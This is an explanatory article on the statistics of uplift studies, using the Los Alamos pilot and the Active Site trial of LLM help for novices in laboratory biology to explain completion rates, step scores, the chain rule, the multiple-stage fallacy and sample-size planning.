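# Measuring whether a tool helps when every step of a task must succeed: end-to-end completion and step-by-step scores

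## Uplift, task chains and the 2025 laboratory trial

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do at a task with a tool than similar people do without it. *Uplift* is that difference. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the tool and 20 of 100 comparable people succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers have run such experiments on tutoring, programming and political persuasion. Some of the recent interest in them comes from the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) might let untrained people do dangerous work in biology.

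Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already do well on written tests in virology. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to an essay from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A written test doesn't show whether a novice could use such answers to get a result in a laboratory, where equipment, manual skill and time all matter. Testing that requires having novices attempt the work in a laboratory and counting how many succeed.

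Laboratory work, like most long projects, is a series of steps, and failing one usually means failing the whole task. When few people in either group finish, a comparison of finishers depends on a handful of individuals, and a tool may help at several steps without visibly changing how many people finish.

The word "uplift" has no settled use. A 2026 framework, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (below, *Principles and Guidelines*), lists some of the disagreements. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to how malicious people might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model, without comparing people. The framework also separates uplift, which implies improvement, from a "treatment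 effect", the statistician's term for a change in either direction. Nobody running an experiment knows the direction in advance, so it is safer to treat uplift as a difference in success that may be zero or negative.

### A three-step chain in numbers

A very small pilot study illustrates the other terms with simple numbers. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had done hands-on laboratory work before, to carry out a three-day biological procedure. The researchers randomly assigned five people to each of two *arms*, as the groups in such an experiment are called. One arm had ChatGPT o1 and the internet; the other had only the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations of AI models, describes this comparison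 as common in AI safety testing.

The procedure was a *task chain*, a set of steps that must all succeed before anyone reaches the goal. On the first attempt, four of the five people without the model got through day one, one of those four got through day two, and that one person also got through day three. The share who finished is the product of the pass rates among those who arrived at each step:

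- internet arm: 4/5 × 1/4 × 1/1 = 1/5
- model arm: 5/5 × 3/5 × 3/3 = 3/5

A *conjunctive criterion* counts a participant as successful only if they succeeded at every required part. In the internet arm, three people passed day one but failed later, and one failed on day one. All four score zero under this criterion.

The *end-to-end completion rate* is the share of everyone assigned to an arm who met that criterion, here 20% without the model and 60% with it. Counting everyone assigned matters because all the people who reached day three passed it, in both arms. A rate calculated only on those people would be 100% in each arm and show no difference.

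A *step score* measures how far a participant got, or which parts succeeded, short of full completion. If participants earn one point for each day passed, those who failed on day two still get a point for day one. The five people in the internet arm then earn 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, an average of 1.2, and the five in the model arm earn 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, an average of 2.2.

Statisticians commonly express the gap between two success rates in three ways. They use "risk" for the probability of any outcome, good or bad, and the names of the three measures reflect that usage.

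- The *risk difference* is the success rate with the tool minus the rate without it: 60% − 20% = 40 percentage points.
- The *risk ratio* is the first rate divided by the second: 60% / 20% = 3.
- The *odds ratio* compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 3/2 with the model and 1/4 without it, and 1.5 / 0.25 = 6.

The risk ratio of 3 and the odds ratio of 6 describe the same ten people, so it helps to check which ratio a headline uses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices answering questions and writing code at a computer, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times "more accurate". This figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is a large gain but a risk ratio of only about 3.4. A reader who multiplied 5% by 4.16 would expect accuracy of nearly 21%.

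The Los Alamos results provide very little evidence of whether the model helped. Three of the four people who finished on the first attempt had the model, but if it had made no difference, chance alone would have put three or more of the four in the model arm about 26% of the time. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck. After a second attempt, four of five participants had finished with the model and either two or three of five without it (the text of the paper supports both figures), so the gap either stayed at 40 percentage points or fell to 20. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the work as a pilot too small for statistical conclusions, and they call uplift "not well defined" as a thing to measure.

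### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site, then named Panoplia Laboratories, ran a much larger experiment on the same question in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public randomized trial of how language models affect novices in this kind of biology. One of the trial's senior authors writes in the METR essay that it cost $1.9 million and that four people worked on it full-time for more than a year.

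The team recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Half came from biology-related fields and another third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned, 76 to the internet arm and 77 to the model arm. Each arm had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August, for a total of 156 hours of laboratory time.

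The internet arm could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, and read discussion forums but not post on them. The model arm could use all of these plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers (filters that block hazardous answers) switched off. The models available at the start included o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. Participants also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they were released in August.

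Control participants in a trial like this may get access to the treatment on their own, which is mostly not a problem in drug trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that they can use commercial AI tools at home, and that search engines increasingly have AI built in. Active Site blocked AI tools on its own laptops and network, including the AI summaries in search results, and prohibited participants from studying the tasks outside sessions. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasional help from AI. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, though the surveys would have missed anyone who used AI and didn't admit it.

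The trial had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid. The next three were the core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Together, the core tasks represent the essential steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth was a measurement task. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to work out which of the laboratory's materials they needed. They could try as often as they liked. For every task, the team set a criterion for success and a lesser one, a *milestone*, which is an intermediate result that researchers define in advance and score as reached or not reached.

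Participants knew which arm they were in, since a chatbot can't be hidden from the person using it, but the people scoring their work did not know. Participants went by code names, two coordinators who took no part in the scoring collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them. The scores also came mostly from instruments rather than from anyone's judgement of technique, which leaves little room for favouritism.

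The team had pre-registered the trial, putting its main hypothesis and outcome on record before participants began. Pre-registration prevents researchers from looking through the results and promoting whichever outcome came out best. After the study ended, the team lowered the threshold for success in virus production because the supplied materials had made the original one unrealistic. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts. The team made both changes before learning who belonged to which arm, so it could not have used them to steer the result.

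### Completion and task-level results

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Active Site chose it because a person who fails at any one of them would fail to construct a virus. Four of 77 people in the model arm (5.2%) and five of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%) succeeded at all three. The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 0.79.

Only nine people finished in total, which is a small number to compare. The P value of 0.759 means the same thing as the 26% in the Los Alamos example. If the models made no difference and the nine finishers had fallen into the arms at random, four or more of them would have been in the model arm about 76% of the time. The test was one-sided, so it looked only for a benefit from the models. Its high P value means that it found no evidence of a benefit, but does not show that the models had no effect. The 95% *confidence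 interval*, a range of effect sizes compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio, so the models could have cut completion to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Active Site's public summary gives a narrower range, 0.69 to 2.4, from a later statistical model that pools all the tasks.

Completion rates in both arms were lower than most people had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 experts and practised forecasters who did not yet know the results. The median prediction was 12% completion without models and 27% with them.

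The results look different when each task is taken separately. Hong and colleagues report differences and ratios for these tasks in their main table of outcomes, and the counts below are the whole numbers that reproduce them. The count for cloning in the model arm, 12 successes out of 77, has a separate check. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and give the same count.

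| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Risk difference (points) | Risk ratio | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | +4.2 | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.192 |
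| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.759 |

The model arm did better at four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level. Which task shows the most uplift depends on the measure. Cell culture has by far the largest risk difference, but RNA quantification has the largest risk ratio. That ratio comes from eight successes against five, and when success is rare, a few people can make the ratio large.

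The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common. For the primary outcome, where almost all participants failed, the odds ratio is 0.78 and the risk ratio is 0.79. For cell culture, where more than half succeeded, the odds ratio is (53/24) / (42/34) = 1.79 and the risk ratio is 1.25. Odds ratios from an easy task and a hard one are therefore not directly comparable.

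Cell culture is the strongest candidate for a real effect. The figures in the table cover all 153 people, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues also analysed only the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 51 of 64 succeeded with the models and 40 of 64 without them (P = 0.025). This lower P value calls for caution because participants stayed or left after random assignment, so the two remaining groups may not be comparable, and the team did not correct for testing several tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which this result would not meet. Restricting the comparison to regular attenders does not reveal a benefit on the primary outcome. The published difference of −1.56 percentage points matches 4 of 64 with the models and 5 of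 64 without them, so all nine people who finished had attended regularly.

The rows of the table are also hard to read as five separate experiments. Participants chose which tasks to work on, some tasks opened later than others, and participants had to succeed with their cells before attempting virus production. A higher success rate at one task could therefore reflect better help with that task or more time left for it. Hong and colleagues say that they cannot separate these influences. The random assignment still supports the overall comparison between arms, but we cannot use it to identify which task an effect came through.

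### What "end-to-end" meant here

Active Site's summary describes success at all three core tasks as success "end-to-end". Hong and colleagues use the phrase more strictly in their list of the trial's limitations, where they say participants "did not integrate them into an end-to-end workflow". Both uses are fair, but the trial's headline figure counts people who passed three separate tests. Nobody had to carry the product of one test through the next to produce a finished virus.

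The team separated the tasks partly for safety, designing them so that their materials did not combine into anything hazardous. It supplied ready-made DNA for virus production, so a participant who had failed at cloning could still succeed at that task. In a connected chain, a flaw in an early product spoils whatever comes after it, and the trial mostly removed that kind of failure. The main exception among the core tasks was virus production, which depended on successful cell culture.

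The trial also started late in the chain and simplified parts of it. Participants worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, so they did not have to acquire anything or set up a laboratory themselves, and the cloning task was easier than its real-world counterpart. Even modest failure rates at the missing stages would lower end-to-end completion considerably. If, for illustration, half of those who passed the core tasks could also have obtained what they needed and set up a laboratory, and half of these could then have joined the tasks into one workflow, the 6.6% in the internet arm would fall to about 1.6%.

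The 6.6% figure may not be an upper limit on what novices could do. Participants had eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask another person for advice. A determined person outside the trial might face none of these restrictions. The effect of AI on the stages missing from the trial, such as planning and organising, is also unknown. These stages involve a lot of reading and writing, so a language model might well help more with them than with work at the bench.

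Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters separately about success at the core tasks over eight weeks and about completing a full protocol over several months. Most respondents expected the two to be closely correlated. This is a considered guess about how well the trial stands in for the real chain of tasks, and no experiment has yet tested it. According to the METR essay, the trial tested only whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks that would otherwise be out of reach, not what AI might do for teams of experts. The trial also used mid-2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that those models made consequential mistakes in the cloning task that 2026 models no longer make.

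### More progress, no more finishers

Besides measuring completion, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm got through each one. The model arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17 because it counts only the core tasks.) People in the model arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The team's statistical models of the step data and the pooled tasks suggested a modest benefit, with considerable uncertainty.

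Leading at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through the rest of the task. Even so, it is odd that the arm that led at almost every step had one fewer finisher.

Active Site attributes the result to chance, because with so few finishers, one or two lucky people can swing it. Two more finishers in the model arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. But the models may also have helped people mainly with steps that were not holding them back, and done little at the *bottleneck*, the step whose failure rate most limits how many participants finish. Molecular cloning is an obvious candidate, because more than four in five people failed it in both arms and the model arm lost its lead at the last step. If the result was due to chance,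 a larger trial would probably have found more finishers with the models than without them. If the models did little at the bottleneck, it might not have. Nine finishers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

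## Estimating how many participants will finish

Planners of an uplift study have to estimate how many people in each arm will finish, because the number of participants they need depends on that estimate. The planners of the Active Site trial expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm to succeed at all three core tasks. At those rates, about 45 people would have finished in a trial of that size, but only nine did. Planners usually calculate such an estimate from a success rate for each step, so it can be wrong because the rates are wrong or because they are combined in the wrong way.

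### The product rule

In the Los Alamos pilot, the share of people who finished was the product of the pass rates among those who arrived at each step. For the internet arm, this was:

4/5 × 1/4 × 1/1 = 1/5

This works because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The second and third fractions are *conditional rates*, meaning success rates among people who have already passed all the earlier steps. If P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A, the general rule is

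P(finish) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

with one factor for each step. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any task chain, however closely the steps are related.

Planners often have a different number for each step, the *plain rate*, which is the share of all participants who succeed at that step regardless of how they do at the others. Multiplying plain rates reliably gives the completion rate only if the steps are independent, meaning that people who pass some steps are no more or less likely than anyone else to pass the rest. P(step 2 | step 1) then equals P(step 2), and likewise for every later step.

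### A gain at one step and a gain at ten

If a task has ten independent steps, each with a success rate of 80%, only 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% of people will pass all ten. A tool that raises the success rate at one step by eight percentage points, to 88%, raises completion by only about one point, to 0.8⁹ × 0.88 = 11.8%. With 100 people per arm, that is about one more finisher, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

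If the tool gives the same help at all ten steps, completion rises to 0.88¹⁰ = 27.9%. The risk ratio is only 1.1 at each step, but it is 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 for completing all ten. Step scores can therefore understate uplift as well as overstate it. A researcher who looked at the steps one by one would see ten differences of eight points, perhaps none of them statistically significant, and might conclude that the tool did little.

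A tool can at most raise the success rate at a step to 100%. This would multiply completion by 1/0.8 = 1.25 if 80% of people already pass the step, and by five if only 20% do. A tool that helps at just one step can therefore have a large effect on completion only if that step is hard.

### Why steps are rarely independent

People who succeed at one step tend to be better than average at the next, because they are more skilled, more careful or simply still turning up. Suppose that half of the participants pass each of the ten steps with probability 95%, and the other half with probability 65%. The plain rate is 80% at every step, as before. Within each half the steps are independent, so we can multiply there and then average the two results:

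½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰ = 30.6%

The product of the plain rates, 10.7%, is barely a third of this. Weaker participants drop out early, so the conditional rate rises from 80% at the first step to 83% at the second and 94% at the tenth. The product would be right only if the people reaching each step were a fresh sample of everyone who started.

Steps can also depend on each other because participants must pass one before attempting another. Suppose half of the participants pass step A, only they may attempt step B, and half of them pass it. A quarter of all participants then pass both steps, so the completion rate is 25%. Multiplying the plain rates gives 50% × 25% = 12.5%, which is too low because the plain rate for B already counts everyone who failed A as not passing B.

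The product can also be too high an estimate of how many people will finish if success at one task makes success at another less likely. This may happen when participants have a fixed amount of time and choose which tasks to work on.

How much small gains compound also depends on how the steps are related. In the example with two halves, suppose the tool helps only the weaker half, raising their chance of success at each step from 65% to 81%. The plain rate rises from 80% to 88% at every step, the same gain that multiplied completion by 2.6 when the steps were independent. Here, completion rises only from 30.6% to 36.0%, a risk ratio of about 1.2. If the tool instead raises the stronger half to 100% and the weaker half to 76%, the plain rates are again 88%, but completion rises to 53.2%, a risk ratio of about 1.7. Because the plain rates are the same in both cases, a planner cannot use them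 alone to predict how much completion will rise.

### What plain rates do establish

Plain rates limit the completion rate even when we know nothing about how the steps depend on each other. Everyone who finishes has passed the hardest step, so the completion rate is at most the lowest plain rate. The share of people who fail at least one step is at most the sum of the failure rates, and it equals that sum only if nobody fails more than one step. With n steps, the completion rate is therefore at least the sum of the plain rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative.

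If two steps each have an 80% success rate, the completion rate must be between 60% and 80%, and it is 64% if the steps are independent. For ten steps at 80%, the limits are zero and 80%, so the step rates alone barely narrow down the completion rate. The limits are useful when each step is easy. For ten steps at 99%, the completion rate is between 90% and 99%, however the steps depend on each other.

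The average number of steps passed is even less informative about completion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports how AI agents did on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, each averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed the whole chain in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Ten runs are few, and Mythos Preview had completed the chain three times in an earlier evaluation. Still, the same average can occur with very different completion rates. An average of about 22 could mean that every run stopped at step 22 and none finished, or that 69% of runs finished and the rest failed at once.

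### The trial's task rates multiplied

The plain rates for the three core tasks in the Active Site trial were 55.3%, 18.4% and 11.8% in the internet arm, and 68.8%, 15.6% and 18.2% in the model arm. Multiplying the rates in each arm gives estimated completion rates of 1.2% and 1.95%, but 6.6% and 5.2% of participants actually finished. The estimate for the model arm is also 1.6 times that for the internet arm, whereas the actual completion rate was higher in the internet arm. So few participants finished, however, that chance could account for this reversal.

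Part of the shortfall arises because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. The 11.8% who produced virus in the internet arm had therefore already succeeded at cell culture, so multiplying by the 55.3% cell culture rate counts that step twice. Leaving out that rate gives 18.4% × 11.8% = 2.2% for the internet arm and 2.8% for the model arm.

Another part comes from people who left early or missed many sessions. They had little chance of succeeding at anything, which ties the tasks together in the same way as low ability would. The trial's published results for the 64 regular attenders in each arm allow the same calculation without them. In numbers of people, the estimates are:

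| Calculation | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all three task rates | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Cloning rate × virus production rate | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| The same, regular attenders only | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Actual finishers | 5 | 4 |

Most of the gap in the internet arm remains after both corrections. If success at cloning and success at virus production were independent among regular attenders, five or more people in that arm would succeed at both about 2% of the time. In the model arm, four or more would do so about 19% of the time, so the evidence of a link is much weaker there.

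Differences in ability are a likely reason for the link. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, which would mean a chance of about 74% compared with 60%. Hong and colleagues tested this only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They also fitted statistical models to the results of all five tasks, some of which included an individual skill level for each participant. The models with individual skill predicted results held out from the fitting much better than those without it, scoring −309.0 against −362.7 (higher is better). But "skill" in these models covers anything that makes a person succeed or fail across tasks, including attendance, so the comparison is stronger evidence that a person's results are linked across tasks than that ability is the cause.

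### How the planners arrived at 18.8%

Based on pilot simulations, the trial's planners assumed success rates without models of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production. They allowed for related tasks by assuming a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, and treated cloning as independent of both.

For two yes-or-no outcomes with plain rates p and q and correlation ρ, the share of people who succeed at both is

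pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The first term is the product under independence, and the second is the adjustment for correlation. For the internet arm, the calculation is:

- cell culture and virus production: 0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) = 0.223 + 0.099 = 0.321
- all three tasks: 0.321 × 0.585 = 0.188, or 18.8%

For participants using the models, the planners assumed success rates of 58%, 85.5% and 63% on the three tasks. The same formula gives 46.1% for completing both correlated tasks (the first and third), and multiplying by 85.5% gives 39.4% for all three. Hong and colleagues report 40.4% and use it to calculate a difference of 21.6 percentage points between the arms. With 39.4%, the difference is 20.6 points.

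Without any correlation, the estimates would have been 13.0% and 31.2%. Allowing for correlation raised both estimates but lowered the expected risk ratio from 2.4 to 2.1.

The planners' rates for the model arm do not fit the trial's rules if they are shares of all participants. The planners assumed that 63% would succeed at virus production but only 58% at cell culture, which participants had to pass first. The 63% makes more sense as a conditional rate, the share of people with healthy cells who then succeed at virus production. In that case, the chain rule needs no adjustment for correlation between those two tasks, and the estimates would be the lower ones, 13.0% and 31.2%. The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse, and the choice between them changes the expected completion rate here by six to eight points.

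The larger error was in the estimated success rates for each task. The estimate for cell culture was close, at 53% against the 55.3% observed in the internet arm, but the estimates for cloning and virus production were each more than three times too high. Errors at different steps multiply, and these two combine to a factor of about 11. The estimate of completion was only 2.9 times too high, because the tasks were more closely linked than the planners had assumed. If cloning had been independent of the other two tasks, about 2.2% of the internet arm would have finished, and the planners' estimate would have been more than eight times too high. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, though less so than the planners.

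A correlation is awkward to plan with because its possible range depends on the success rates. With the rates observed in the internet arm, the correlation between cell culture and virus production would be only 0.33 even if everyone who produced virus had first succeeded at cell culture, so a correlation of 0.40 is impossible. A conditional rate, meaning the share of participants reaching a step who pass it, has no such restriction and is easier to check in a pilot.

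### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, in an article that listed six stages Trump would have to survive. Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses the article as an example of a more general mistake, in which someone lists stages that must all succeed, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a very small number. Six stages at 50% each come to 1.6%, so a forecaster can reach such a figure without thinking any one stage especially unlikely.

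The chain rule is correct, and the fallacy comes from the probabilities people put into it. They don't raise their estimates for later stages enough, even though anyone who passes the early ones is probably stronger than expected. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome that skip some of the stages.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, uses betting odds to illustrate the reluctance to give single steps high probabilities. By late March, prediction markets put Trump's chance of nomination at 75%. That is roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates times a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. A cautious forecaster might have thought both figures overconfident, but lower estimates would have contradicted the market. The effect grows with the number of steps. Someone who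 never goes above 80% for a single step cannot give a ten-step chain more than 10.7%, however strong the evidence.

One surprising nomination does not prove that 2% was a bad estimate. Two examples also don't show that the method usually fails, as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work as a worse example of the fallacy than Silver's. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps. He argues that breaking a large uncertainty into steps makes people think each one through and protects them from the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's projects to go better than they do. He adds that businesses routinely multiply step rates to estimate how many potential customers will buy, and do fairly well.

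The business example works because a company can count how many people reach each stage and how many of those go on to the next, so its rates are both measured and conditional. The planner of an uplift study can do the same after a good pilot, but before one has to rely on judgement, much as Silver did. Yudkowsky warns about estimates that are too low, but judgement can also err the other way. In the Active Site estimate, the step rates and their product were both too high. One simple safeguard is to ask experts for the overall completion rate as well as the conditional rates. If the completion rate differs from the product of the conditional rates, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

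### Risk models built from step probabilities

Some models of the risk from AI misuse multiply expert estimates for each step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, each for one type of attacker, target and method. It divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumes that an attacker must succeed at every step included.

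A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure. The modellers first estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, the modellers draw many random samples from the range of values each expert considers plausible to produce a distribution for the overall risk.

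The experts estimated the probability of passing each step given success at the previous step, but the chain rule requires the probability given success at *all* the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough. That is true if nobody can pass a step without having passed everything before it, but otherwise the estimated completion rate can be far off. In the example with a stronger and a weaker half, where everyone could attempt every step, 82.8% of people who passed one step also passed the next. Using that rate for steps two to ten gives a completion rate of 14.7%, about half of the true 30.6%.

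Conditioning on the AI system's benchmark score accounts for some of the missing dependence between steps. A more capable system probably helps at many steps at once, so once its capability is fixed, success at one step is less informative about success at the next. Multiplying within each half of the participants before averaging works the same way. Building separate models for amateurs, criminal groups and state-backed hackers should have a similar effect, since it holds the attacker's skill roughly constant. Attackers of the same type still differ, and neither method accounts for those differences.

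Experts also disagree, and one who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about all of them, so Murray and colleagues take every number in a given sample from the same expert. If one expert gives each of ten steps a 95% chance of success and another gives each 65%, multiplying each expert's numbers separately and then averaging the results gives 30.6%. Averaging the experts at each step and then multiplying gives 10.7%. Sampling one expert at a time accounts for correlation between that expert's errors, but not for dependence between the steps of a real attack.

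They also checked for the kind of double counting that cell culture causes in the trial. If the probabilities of other steps already reflected an attacker's success at avoiding detection, they left out the step for avoiding detection or set its probability to 100%. They also allowed for alternative routes, which people who commit the multiple-stage fallacy overlook. If an attacker can try two independent methods that each work half the time, the step succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 50% if the attacker can try only one.

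To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask for new estimates at steps where success without AI was already 85% or higher. This matters little at any one such step, since even perfect help would multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/0.85 = 1.18. Across five such steps, though, these gains could compound to multiply it by as much as 2.25. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

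Anterola and colleagues model cyberattacks with the full chain rule, making the probability of success at each phase conditional on success at all the earlier ones. But they acknowledge that the model leaves out correlation between stages and does not adjust the probabilities for the attacker's skill. They describe their inputs as illustrative values they chose themselves. Using the chain rule does not help much if the probabilities entered into it are really unconditional rates.

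Estimating the completion rate for a ten-step chain takes only ten conditional rates, one for each step. Modelling every relationship between the steps would take far more information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. Those correlations matter for other questions, such as how likely someone who failed at step four would have been to pass step seven. The paper recommends no single structure, but notes that Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each probability can depend on others, can represent links that simpler models leave out.

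*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) treats expert judgement as a starting point for estimating the conditional rates, to be supplemented later by direct measurements, including uplift studies. Jackson and colleagues add that as AI spreads into ordinary use, data on what people achieve without it will become harder to find, and experiments with recruited participants may be the only way to get a baseline. Such experiments measure the early steps of a chain best, because most participants reach them and few reach the later ones. In the internet arm of the Active Site trial, 14 people succeeded at cloning and five of them finished, so the estimated chance of finishing after cloning is 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13% to 65%.

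## Choosing a sample size when few will finish

The Active Site trial had 153 participants, far more than the Los Alamos pilot, but its main result was still very uncertain. When success is rare, the precision of a comparison depends mostly on how many people finish, so enrolling more people helps only if it produces more finishers.

### How nine finishers give a wide interval

Statisticians calculate the uncertainty of a risk ratio on a logarithmic scale, where a halving and a doubling are equally far from no effect. If a of n₁ people succeed with the tool and b of n₂ succeed without it, the *standard error* of the log risk ratio is

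√(1/a + 1/b − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂)

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial many times. For 4 successes out of 77 and 5 out of 76, it is:

√(1/4 + 1/5 − 1/77 − 1/76) = √(0.250 + 0.200 − 0.013 − 0.013) = 0.651

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For the ratio itself, this means dividing and multiplying by e^(1.96 × 0.651) = 3.58, which gives an interval from 0.79 / 3.58 = 0.22 to 0.79 × 3.58 = 2.83. Hong and colleagues published a slightly narrower interval, 0.24 to 2.62, because they used the Koopman method, which is more reliable for small counts.

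Nearly all of the standard error comes from the 1/4 and 1/5 terms. If ten times as many people had enrolled and the same nine had finished, the standard error would have been slightly larger, at 0.67. Cell culture had 53 and 42 successes in the same trial, and its standard error is 0.13.

Two more finishers in the model arm would have raised the risk ratio to 1.18, but the interval would still have run from about 0.4 to 3.7. With five finishers in the internet arm, the model arm would have needed 13 to show a statistically significant benefit, a risk ratio of about 2.6.

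### The sample-size formula

*Power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. To choose a sample size, planners need the success rate they expect in each arm, the power they want, and the risk of a false positive they will accept. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of participants per arm is

n = [z_α × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

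The values z_α and z_β come from the normal distribution. Active Site chose a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive risk, so z_α = 1.645, and 90% power, so z_β = 1.282. With the planned completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, the calculation is:

n = [1.645 × √0.4168 + 1.282 × √0.3934]² / 0.216² = 3.48 / 0.0467 ≈ 75

The team aimed to enrol 160 people to allow for dropouts. The table shows results from the same formula for other cases, including the chain of ten independent steps, each of which 80% of people pass.

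| Comparison | Rate without tool | Rate with tool | Participants per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion as planned | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| Completion as outside forecasters expected | 12% | 27% | 118 |
| Doubling of the observed completion rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 |
| Ten-step chain, help at one step: completion | 10.7% | 11.8% | about 15,000 |
| Same chain: that step alone, scored on everyone | 80% | 88% | about 360 |
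| Ten-step chain, help at every step: completion | 10.7% | 27.9% | about 90 |

The trial was planned to detect slightly more than a doubling of the success rate. Detecting a doubling from the internet arm's actual rate would take over four times as many people. When success is rare, halving the starting rate roughly doubles the sample needed to detect a given ratio. At the trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, 700 participants would cost about $8.7 million, though this is a rough figure because some costs do not rise with enrolment.

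The required sample depends on the square of the difference, so when the tool helps at one step of the ten-step chain, measuring completion takes about 40 times as many people as measuring that step. The figure of 360 assumes that everyone attempts the step, including people who failed an earlier one. If the step comes last and only people who passed the other nine can attempt it, 13% of participants reach it, and the study needs about 2,700 people per arm.

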